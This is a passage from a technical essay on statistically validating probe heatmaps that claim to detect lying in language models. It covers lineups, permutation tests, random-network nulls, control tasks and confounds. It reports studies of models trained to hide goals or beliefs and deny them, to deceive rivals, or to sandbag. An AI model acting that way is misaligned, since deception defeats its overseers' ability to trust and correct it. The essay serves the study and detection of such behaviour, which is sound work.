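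In the Rorschach procedure, described in *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010), an analyst looks at a series of null plots, made so that the claimed pattern should be absent, and reports any discoveries. All of these are false, so their frequency estimates that analyst's error rate. For a probe heatmap, this would replace the invented 5% at the start with a measured number. The paper suggests occasionally slipping in the real plot to keep the analyst alert, much as airport scanners sometimes insert pictures of bags containing weapons.

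The other procedure is the lineup, named after the police practice. Someone hides the real plot at a random position among 19 null plots and asks a person who has never seen it which of the 20 is most different. If the real plot is no different in kind from the others, the chance of picking it is 1 in 20, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. This holds whatever feature the person based their choice on, even if they can't name it. Lineups also work for coloured plots. *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) describes one with a real map among 24 maps that have no spatial pattern, where a correct pick gives p = 1/25 = 0.04.

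With K readers, the usual p-value is the probability that at least k of them would pick the real plot by luck:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to K

C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i readers out of K. Buja and colleagues print the probability as P(X ≤ k), which is evidently a mistake, since their own example uses the upper tail. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) correctly uses the upper tail.

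| Readers | One picks the real plot | Two do | Three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | | |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

One correct pick out of ten is therefore no evidence at all, while three out of ten is fairly strong.

These numbers assume that the readers choose independently, but people tend to notice the same things. Suppose five readers with identical taste look at the same 20 plots. They will always agree, so if the real plot is just another null plot, all five will pick it 1 time in 20, whereas the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 3 million. Giving each reader a fresh set of 19 null plots lowers the true probability only to 1 in 96, because all five would pick the real plot only if it stood out more than all 95 null plots. VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues propose a correction in *Statistical significance calculations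 for scenarios in visual inference* that allows some panels to attract more attention than others.

### Running a lineup on heatmaps

One can score a random text from the fixed sample with the real probe and with 19 null probes, such as probes fitted to shuffled labels. All 20 heatmaps need the same text, excluded tokens and colour bar, with z-scores computed separately for each probe. Otherwise a reader might pick the real heatmap only because it is brighter.

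A script should arrange the panels and hide the position of the real plot, even from the person who shows them. The R package nullabor, which *Advanced plots and inference* demonstrates, prints that position in code, and the analyst decrypts it after choosing a panel. Someone who makes a heatmap can be its reader only once, and only before seeing the real plot. Afterwards they may recognise it, so in practice most authors will need a colleague to be the reader.

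Asking readers "Which plot is most different?" can detect any difference, including an unimportant one such as smoother rows. If the words appear under the columns, the author can instead ask "Which plot best marks where the speaker is lying?", which is closer to what most authors want to claim. A reader who guesses still has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right plot. But a question the author writes after seeing the plot can give the answer away, as "Which plot is reddest over 'saw'?" might. Readers should write down why they chose a plot before they learn the answer, because the feature they noticed may not be the one the author had in mind.

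If a reader fails to pick the real plot out of a lineup, that is only weak evidence that the plot shows nothing real. Buja and colleagues hid HSBC's daily stock returns among shuffled copies. They expected readers to struggle to find the real series for 2005, a calm year. The series for 1998 to 2005 contained two bursts of volatility and was much easier to spot. A 40-token reply may likewise be too short, and it makes sense to try several texts, each with a different reader so that nobody learns to recognise the real probe's style. Null plots can also have distracting features. In a lineup of wage curves, random wiggles at the ends of the null curves were more prominent than the real difference in the middle, so readers were told to concentrate on the range with the most data.

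*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) objects more broadly that reading a lineup is not simply an unbiased statistical test, because the result also depends on the viewer's eyesight and the plot's design. This mostly affects how likely a reader is to notice a real difference. It does not make a single reader more likely to pick the real plot by luck, as long as that plot's position is random and nothing else gives it away.

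A successful lineup rules out only the kind of null plot the researcher used. A probe that responds to the word "gun" would stand out from shuffled-label probes just as a probe for violent intent would. Twenty panels of 32 layers by 40 tokens are a lot to take in, so it may be better to show a few layers, chosen beforehand, than to shrink the whole grid.

### Feeling that a plot makes sense

Evidence from a simpler system suggests that readers often don't notice when a heatmap gives them no real understanding. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 crowdworkers to learn how a program classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up dictionary scores for each word and made systematic mistakes, for instance with negations. Participants saw 20 examples, predicted the program's answers for new sentences, and rated six statements such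 as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior" from 1 to 7.

The researchers added random noise to the word scores shown to two groups of 25 people. These groups predicted the program's answers less well than people who saw the scores without noise (p < 0.001 at both noise levels). But they felt just as able to predict the answers, even though two of the example sentences appeared twice so that people could notice inconsistent answers. Across all 200 participants, the correlation between how predictable the program felt and how well people predicted its answers was 0.05.

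The other six groups saw the noiseless program. They were given a heatmap of the word scores, a bar chart of the same scores or no explanation, each with or without a box for trying out new sentences. People who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable than people who saw bar charts did (p = 0.01), but the format had no detectable effect on how well they predicted it. The experiment can't show whether heatmaps raised people's confidence or bar charts lowered it.

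The noisy groups saw no explanations, so this is not evidence that people overlook noise in a heatmap. With 25 people per group, the study could also have missed a small drop in how predictable people found the program. People who felt more able to predict the program did predict it somewhat better, in a statistical model that allowed curved relationships and accounted for trust and other factors.

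Schuff, Adel and Vu suggest that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, and mistook this for knowledge of the program. In a separate study with coloured shapes and arbitrary classes, where people had no such intuitions, ratings did vary with how predictable the system was. If this explanation is right, heatmaps of lying are risky because readers already have opinions about which words in a text are dishonest.

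A prediction test can separate the two. After studying heatmaps of 20 texts, a reader gets 20 new texts without colours and says which of two marked tokens in each will score higher. Guessing would give about 10 correct answers, and 15 or more only 2% of the time. A second group should take the test after reading the same 20 texts without any colours. If the second group does equally well, the first group succeeded by using general ideas about lying and learned nothing about the probe from the heatmaps.

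## Comparing the heatmap with plots that should show nothing

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels (small cubes of the scan) for a difference between the photo periods and the rest periods. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

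That threshold should let through about 8 of 8,064 voxels by chance, so a few hits mean very little. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels were left, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues (2010) reported that 193 of 260 studies from 2008 in *NeuroImage* had made such a correction, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how people think about these corrections.

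Even a heatmap of an ordinary reply will usually have some bright cells. Suppose a cell counts as bright if it scores higher than 95% of tokens in neutral text at the same layer. A grid of 40 tokens by 32 layers has 1,280 cells, so an ordinary reply will have 64 bright cells on average.

### Why false cells form patches

Neighbouring cells tend to have similar values, so cells that are bright by chance often form clusters. Readers would probably ignore 64 bright cells if they were scattered at random. In the salmon scan, the analysis software had averaged each voxel with others up to several millimetres away, and the noisiest voxels were already close together. In a heatmap, the running sum links each cell to those above and below it, and attention spreads information between tokens.

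As an extreme case, suppose all 32 cells in a column always agree. The average reply still has 64 bright cells, but they now form two bars that run the full height of the plot. About 13% of replies have no bright cells at all, and 14% have four or more bars.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,280 cells, 0.05 becomes about 0.00004, which corresponds to a z-score of 3.95 if neutral scores follow a normal distribution. The correction is still valid when cells are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary. In the extreme case, the cells are so correlated that they amount to only 40 separate tests, and a z-score of 3.0 would be enough. Real heatmaps fall between these two cases, and we can't tell where by looking at them.

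### Testing the largest cell or patch

A permutation test gets around this by measuring how bright the brightest cell becomes when there is nothing to find. As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain images, a map contains a false positive exactly when its largest value exceeds the threshold, so the largest value is all we need to record. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is the standard introduction to the method. For a heatmap it could work like this:

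1. Shuffle the labels of the training texts and refit the probes at all 32 layers.
2. Redraw the heatmap of the same text, with z-scores based on the new probes' scores on neutral text.
3. Write down the largest absolute z-score anywhere in the grid.
4. Repeat this 999 times and add the real heatmap's largest value to the list.

Every layer needs the same shuffled labels to preserve the correlations between layers. All tokens of a text should also share a label, and if the texts come in matched pairs, labels should be swapped only within pairs. A cell's corrected p-value is the share of the 1,000 recorded values that are at least as large as its z-score. By the rule in *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*, the 5% threshold is the 51st largest of these values.

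The same procedure works for patches. One picks a cutoff in advance, such as z = 2, groups touching cells above it, adds up the z-scores in each group and records the largest total. Twelve touching cells with z-scores of 2.5 each add up to 30, so this version can detect a broad, moderate pattern that the largest-cell test would miss.

However, each patch gets only one p-value, which doesn't test where the patch begins or ends. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* says that a significant patch in a brain recording is evidence that two conditions differ, but not that they differ in a particular area between two particular times. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, shows one reason for this by simulating recordings with a real effect at the last five of 20 time points. As the effect grew stronger, the patch test produced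 more false positives among the other 15 points, because noise right next to the effect joined the patch. The largest-value test didn't have this problem. So even if the patch over "never saw it" is significant, the lie may not begin at "never".

Shuffling labels has another complication here that it doesn't have with brain scans, where each voxel has its own test: all 40 cells in a heatmap row share one probe. If the layer 12 probe has learned anything real from its labels, the hypothesis behind the shuffling is false for the entire row, and the test can't show which tokens are responsible. To test a particular reply, it is better to keep the real probe and change the text, which also requires no refitting. One could score 200 honest replies of the same length and record the brightest cell in each. If the brightest cell in the reply being tested is brighter than those in 190 of the honest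 replies, the reply stands out from honest replies in general, which is what a user of a lie detector wants to know.

Any strict correction will hide some real effects. Taylor and colleagues compare the result in brain imaging to the tip of an iceberg, because the correction reduces statistical power and leaves many meaningful effects below the threshold. The corrected threshold is therefore best used for choosing which cells to outline, with the others faded.

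### Choosing what to randomise

Shuffling labels is only one way to make a null plot. Each alternative destroys something different and so answers a different question.

| Null plot | Question it answers | Refit the probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Does the pattern depend on the labels? | Yes |
| Random directions instead of probes | Would an arbitrary direction look much the same? | No |
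| Random rotation of the activations | Does the pattern depend on individual neurons? | Yes, but it changes nothing for most probes |
| Random weights throughout | Does the pattern require any training? | Yes |
| Random layers, trained starting vectors | Do the trained layers add to what the words already carry? | Yes |
| Partly trained checkpoints | How much training does the pattern require? | Yes |

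Shuffled labels are usually a harder test than random directions. When we split texts into two random groups, the gap between the group means tends to be largest along the directions in which activations vary most. A probe fitted to shuffled labels therefore picks up the main patterns in the data, such as differences in topic, while a random direction gives them no special weight. A heatmap that only reflects topic could look quite different from the random-direction heatmaps but similar to the shuffled-label ones.

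A random rotation turns all the activations at a layer together, preserving the distances and angles between them. In the toy example, the probe (2, 1) and the activation (3, 3) had a dot product of 9. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (−3, 3), and the dot product is still 9. The difference of class means, principal component analysis and logistic regression with the usual penalty all rotate with the data. Refitting them after a rotation reproduces the original heatmap exactly, so the comparison can't reveal a problem. Using the old probe on the rotated activations is the same as using a random direction on the original ones, which repeats the random-direction test. Rotation is more useful for testing whether a single neuron represents a concept, since it spreads each neuron's value over all the others.

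Probes refitted to networks with random weights often do surprisingly well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, studied ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. They kept the trained word vectors, randomized the weights above them, and fitted probes for several grammatical tasks.

| Probe accuracy (%) | Word vectors only | First layer, random | First layer, trained |
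|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Types of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Relation between two nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |

The random layer helps because it mixes neighbouring words, which gives the probe some context even though the layer is untrained. For parts of speech, training the layers adds only 2.1 percentage points, so comparing 97.8% with guessing would greatly overstate what training contributes.

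*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which methods other than probes also produced plausible results on random networks. These include methods that look for features without labels and methods that search for the circuit responsible for a behaviour.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe might also succeed by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe could do this. To test a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

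| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it memorised so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) and barely better than on an untrained network (96.3%). But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on the grammatical information the model has encoded.

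Most heatmaps use linear probes, which did best here but still scored 71.2% on random tags, which takes a lot of memorisation. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can generally separate up to about 8,000 vectors into two arbitrary groups. To test a dishonesty probe trained on individual tokens, one could label each word in the vocabulary "honest" or "dishonest" at random and fit the same kind of probe to those labels. If this control probe reaches 90% on new texts and the real probe reaches 95%, the real one might have learned little more than which words go with which label.

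Researchers can also design control tasks around other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A lie probe would need the same check if the lies in its training texts tend to come near the end.

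For probes that predict a quantity, selectivity can be calculated from a ratio of errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the geographic targets ten times and reports 1 − (real error / average shuffled error). If the real error were 300 km and the average shuffled error were 1,000 km, selectivity would be 0.7.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to using the control task. They point out that a lookup table is the best solution to that task, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also memorise much of their language. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, whatever its selectivity.

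Pimentel and colleagues base their argument on a result from information theory. A model computes its activations from the text, so the activations can't contain more information about grammar than the text does. If different texts always give different activations, the activations contain just as much. We would therefore learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may instead want to know how easy the information is to extract, which nobody had defined well. The objection is weaker for heatmaps because people who use a linear probe generally do care about ease of extraction, but the model still doesn't create the information a probe finds.

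"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes comparing the activation with a vector that depends only on the word. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Ordinary word vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23, so context reduced it by a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT beat the word vectors in only five of eleven languages. In theory BERT can't do worse than the word vectors, but the probes had limited training data.

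The two approaches may not differ much in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows mathematically that they have very similar errors, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls them almost equivalent. The experimental support is weaker. Across three languages, the correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16. But even two versions of the same criterion, one based on accuracy and the other on a finer measure of error, had correlations of 0.06 to 0.18.

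Another objection is that control tasks don't isolate the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random tags, but other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. Its accuracy on random tags fell when the language model had random weights. So the score also depends on how clearly the model's activations identify each word, and low selectivity may come from the model rather than the probe.

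Voita and Titov kept the control task but, instead of accuracy, measured how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender and receiver both train a probe on a small part of the data, use it to encode and decode the next part, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The probe can learn a real pattern from a few examples, which keeps the message short. On ELMo's word vectors, a small network was more accurate with random tags (96.3%) than with real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Accuracy favored the random tags in 8 of the 10 probe designs they tried, while message length favored them in none. A simple equivalent for a heatmap is to fit the real and control probes to 10, 20, 40 and 80 texts and compare how fast they improve.

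### The dead salmons of AI interpretability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025 and revised since, combines the random-network test with the salmon example. Its opening plot resembles a heatmap. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. One axis shows the layers, and the other shows principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They coloured a cell if its values correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. This BERT had learned nothing, yet many readers would take the coloured cells for places where BERT represents sentiment.

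With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to colour a cell. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of cells, and they don't expect the cells to stay coloured after such a correction. However, a probe trained on the same random layers also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, and the number of cells doesn't account for that result.

Unlike the dead salmon, which had no information about the photographs, a random network does receive the text. It gives "terrible" the same random starting vector every time, so the activations for reviews containing that word shift in a consistent direction, which a probe can learn. Sentiment can therefore be decoded from the random network, and the same score on a trained network doesn't show that it has learned to represent sentiment.

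To avoid this mistake, the paper compares the real result with results from B randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the real network among the candidates, so p can never be zero. Its smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. Likewise, the smallest possible p in a lineup with 19 null plots is 1/20. Testing all 1,280 cells of a heatmap separately with a Bonferroni correction would take 25,599 random networks, which is another reason to test only the largest cell.

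The paper says no dead salmons can remain if the null randomises every weight. This is slightly too strong, because a random network tested against other random networks will still pass 5% of the time.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks. For each task, they used 100 randomised networks and ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out every example once.

| Task | Model and data | Against guessing | Against random networks |
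|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 review sentences | All layers far better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | Well above the baseline, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better, by much less |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160m, names of places | Far better, even from the starting vectors | The final layers better |

The sentiment result doesn't rule out that BERT encodes sentiment. The later layers did progressively better relative to the random networks, and a larger sample might have separated the two. For parts of speech, the paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already in the token vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

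For places, the random networks kept Pythia's trained starting vectors. A probe on those vectors alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, meaning it explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. At the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, mostly because the random networks differed so little from one another. If their R² values had a standard deviation of 0.002, a gap of only 0.05 would equal 25 standard deviations. A heatmap's author should therefore report the gap itself along with the p-value.

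### Four ways to fail, and the replies

The paper sorts failures into four types. Here is what each might look like in a heatmap:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample or the random seed, or the author forgot to correct for 1,280 cells.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, for instance because no linear probe can read the concept.
- Non-identifiability: several probes fit the data equally well but colour a new text differently.
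- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the author measures whether dishonesty is decodable and reports that the model computes it.

The opening plot combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null models help with much of the mismatch. The paper considers non-identifiability the deeper problem, because more data won't help if the question has several equally good answers. It recommends restricting probes to simpler explanations, for example by penalising large weights.

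The paper also answers five alternative views. One is that better methods will solve these problems without any new statistics. The paper replies that many improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. Another view is that a network implements one true algorithm. The paper replies that people who believe this still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. A third is that simplicity should decide between explanations. The paper partly agrees, but gives an example of two equally simple explanations that fit equally well.

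A fourth view treats explanations as descriptive statistics. This works for the claim that dishonesty is decodable, but not for the causal claim that a component carries out some step. Finally, pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it is useful. The paper takes a similar position but points out that a usefulness score without a baseline can also look good when there is nothing to find.

The reply to the first view is the least convincing. It shows that statistics helped improve the methods, but not that every method needs the paper's whole framework. The practical advice holds either way, and several of the nulls require no more than one pass of the text through the model.

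### What passing a null does not show

If the dishonest training texts contain more denials than the honest ones, a probe that only detects denials will easily beat shuffled labels. It may also beat random weights, because a trained model probably recognises denials better than a random one. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model has seen test questions during training, therefore adds a second control besides randomised labels. It builds the strongest classifier it can from surface differences between the two sets of questions and requires the probe to beat that classifier.

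A heatmap that looks no different from the null plots doesn't show that a concept is absent, and neither does a dark cell. These comparisons also can't show whether the model uses the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested whether probes can detect features that a task doesn't require. It trained models to judge how two sentences relate, using data in which a particular feature was irrelevant. In one dataset, every example was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes could still detect such features in the trained models.

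## Checking whether the probe follows the concept or the words

A probe that beats the null plots has picked up a real difference between its two sets of training texts, but it may not be the difference the researcher meant. Texts that contain lies also tend to differ from honest ones in subject, tone and vocabulary, and often in what the prompt told the model to do. The labels fit all of these differences about equally well. If a lie probe has learned one of them instead of lying, its heatmap might look like this:

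| What the probe has learned | Likely appearance | A text that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A topic, such as crime | Mildly bright from the point where the subject becomes clear | An accurate news report of a burglary |
| A defensive tone | Bright wherever the speaker protests | An innocent person's angry denial |
| Role-play | Bright over everything a character says | A pirate who gives the correct date |
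| An instruction in the prompt | The whole reply slightly bright from its first token | A true statement after "pretend to be dishonest" |
| A single word | A narrow column that starts in the earliest layers and recurs with the word | "I need to lie down" |

The appearances are only rough guides, because attention can carry a word's influence to later tokens. The texts in the last column are more reliable.

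### Harmless words with high scores

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted separate probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten harmful prompts for each kind and ten ordinary prompts for comparison. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out examples. The researchers then ran 300 prompts from another dataset through the model and listed the highest-scoring words. For the employment-scam probe at layer 11, the top ten included "website" and "culprit", but also "stopped" (0.96 out of 1), "say" (0.94) and "top" (0.93).

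More worryingly, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their ten top words, including "Talal", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". Weapons and data theft have little to do with each other, so both probes were probably responding to the same few news-like passages.

Shah and colleagues concluded that token scores don't always match real harm, and that heatmaps need normalisation and careful visual inspection. Inspection is how one notices words like "say" and "top", but it works badly on the texts they plotted. They wrote one prompt by hand to include all five kinds of harm they had sampled, and picked others because those contained top-scoring words. A probe for harm and a probe for harm-related vocabulary would colour much the same words in such texts. They also scaled each text separately, so the highest-scoring word would be fully red even in a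 harmless text such as a soup recipe.

### What lie probes learn from their training texts

Much of the work on lie probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). They reused Zou and colleagues' pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, but fitted the probe with logistic regression and dropped the last five tokens of each fact. A reply that breaks off at "The blue whale is the" could still end truthfully or falsely, so they hoped the probe would learn an intention to deceive. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the resulting AUROCs on new deception scenarios as 0.96 to 0.999.

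Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 96% of role-played lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) later found, in *Did you lie?*, that the released code set this threshold from individual token scores, although replies are classified by their average score. When they set it from reply averages, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

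Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted the same kind of probe to a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, and found that it flagged many harmless passages of fiction. On questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. In one of their token-by-token plots, the prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe marks the answer as deceptive. Another probe, fitted with instructions about outright lies, marks it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the original probe marks true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which could explain the low AUROC.

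They also fitted 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than content, but it fits just as well with the probes detecting the instruction.

Natarajan and colleagues wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, to make a specialised probe for each. Over ten datasets, the original probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. A single replacement probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they picked the probes after seeing the results. They therefore also wrote new test texts for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the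 original in 12 of the 16 cases but ranked in the top three in only 8. Some of the specialised probes are also nearly interchangeable. The scores of the "forgery" and "white lie" probes have a correlation of at least 0.84, so heatmaps with those labels would look much alike.

### Separating the lie from the role

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests whether probes can distinguish lying from playing a part. Its dataset has 8,916 answers from three models, which answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But every false answer came after a character prompt and every true one after the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both the true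 and the false answer after the same character prompt.

They also built three datasets in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: worked examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
- Persona belief: the prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to say so.
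- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0 means the probe always rates the false answer as more truthful. The "Did you lie?" probe, from Cooney and colleagues, reads the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained their probe on true and false replies to identical prompts.

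| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

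The probe from Zou and colleagues, the kind used in the LAT scan, scored the wrong answer as more honest in about 93% of comparisons in the compliance test. A heatmap made with this probe would tend to show "[11]" as more honest than "(13)".

The new probe's training texts include prompts that demand false answers, so its perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising. The 0.976 is better evidence because the training texts contained no such characters. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The definition of a lie is also open to objection, since it covers any statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that does not flag the flat-earther's claim as a lie may be correctly detecting what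 the character believes.

Jayabahu shows that a probe can score far below 0.5 even when the model isn't hiding the truth from it, though such scores are easily misread as evidence of hiding. In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires always match, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be reading either. On a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, this probe scored 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, but the activations clearly still contained the information.

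Refitting the probe can produce the same reversal. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of a prompt on one model. For one version, a probe refitted to that version's ally trials scored 0.080 on the rival trials, while a probe fitted once to a reference prompt scored 0.986. Both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials. It is therefore safer to use the same probe for every prompt when comparing heatmaps across prompts.

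### The case for lie probes

A probe that fails on new texts may have missed a signal that was there. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played lies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. The AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 for its reports about such trades, and 0.606 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

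They then reduced the activations to their first 100 principal components and searched for a few that worked on the new data. With 8 to 15 components on average, a probe still trained only on role-played lies reached AUROCs of about 0.93 on the trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labels from the new datasets, so these figures are upper limits. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without seeing the new data, the AUROCs were 0.881 and 0.662. The ordinary probe had apparently put too much weight on features specific to role-play.

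Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 models and got encouraging results for prompted lies. Detectors generally did better on more capable models, and the Goldowsky-Dill design had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest replies classified correctly) of 0.84. They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, which the models mentioned in their private reasoning but denied in their replies. On these models, the balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill design fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, and that of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill design fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold explains part of the drop.

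*Telling FIBS* has the strongest evidence that a probe can detect more than wording. Its 163,016 training conversations often end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the same "Yes" is true in some and false in others. The researchers tested the resulting probe on two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. With the private reasoning removed, the probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

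The words can't explain this result, but the probe might still be detecting which of the two models produced the activations, since their weights differ. In another test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which makes that explanation less likely. The success of the probe in the denial test shows that the activations contain the information. But that probe is a small transformer that combines six layers and many tokens, so its success doesn't validate a heatmap in which a linear probe scores each cell separately.

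### Same words, different condition

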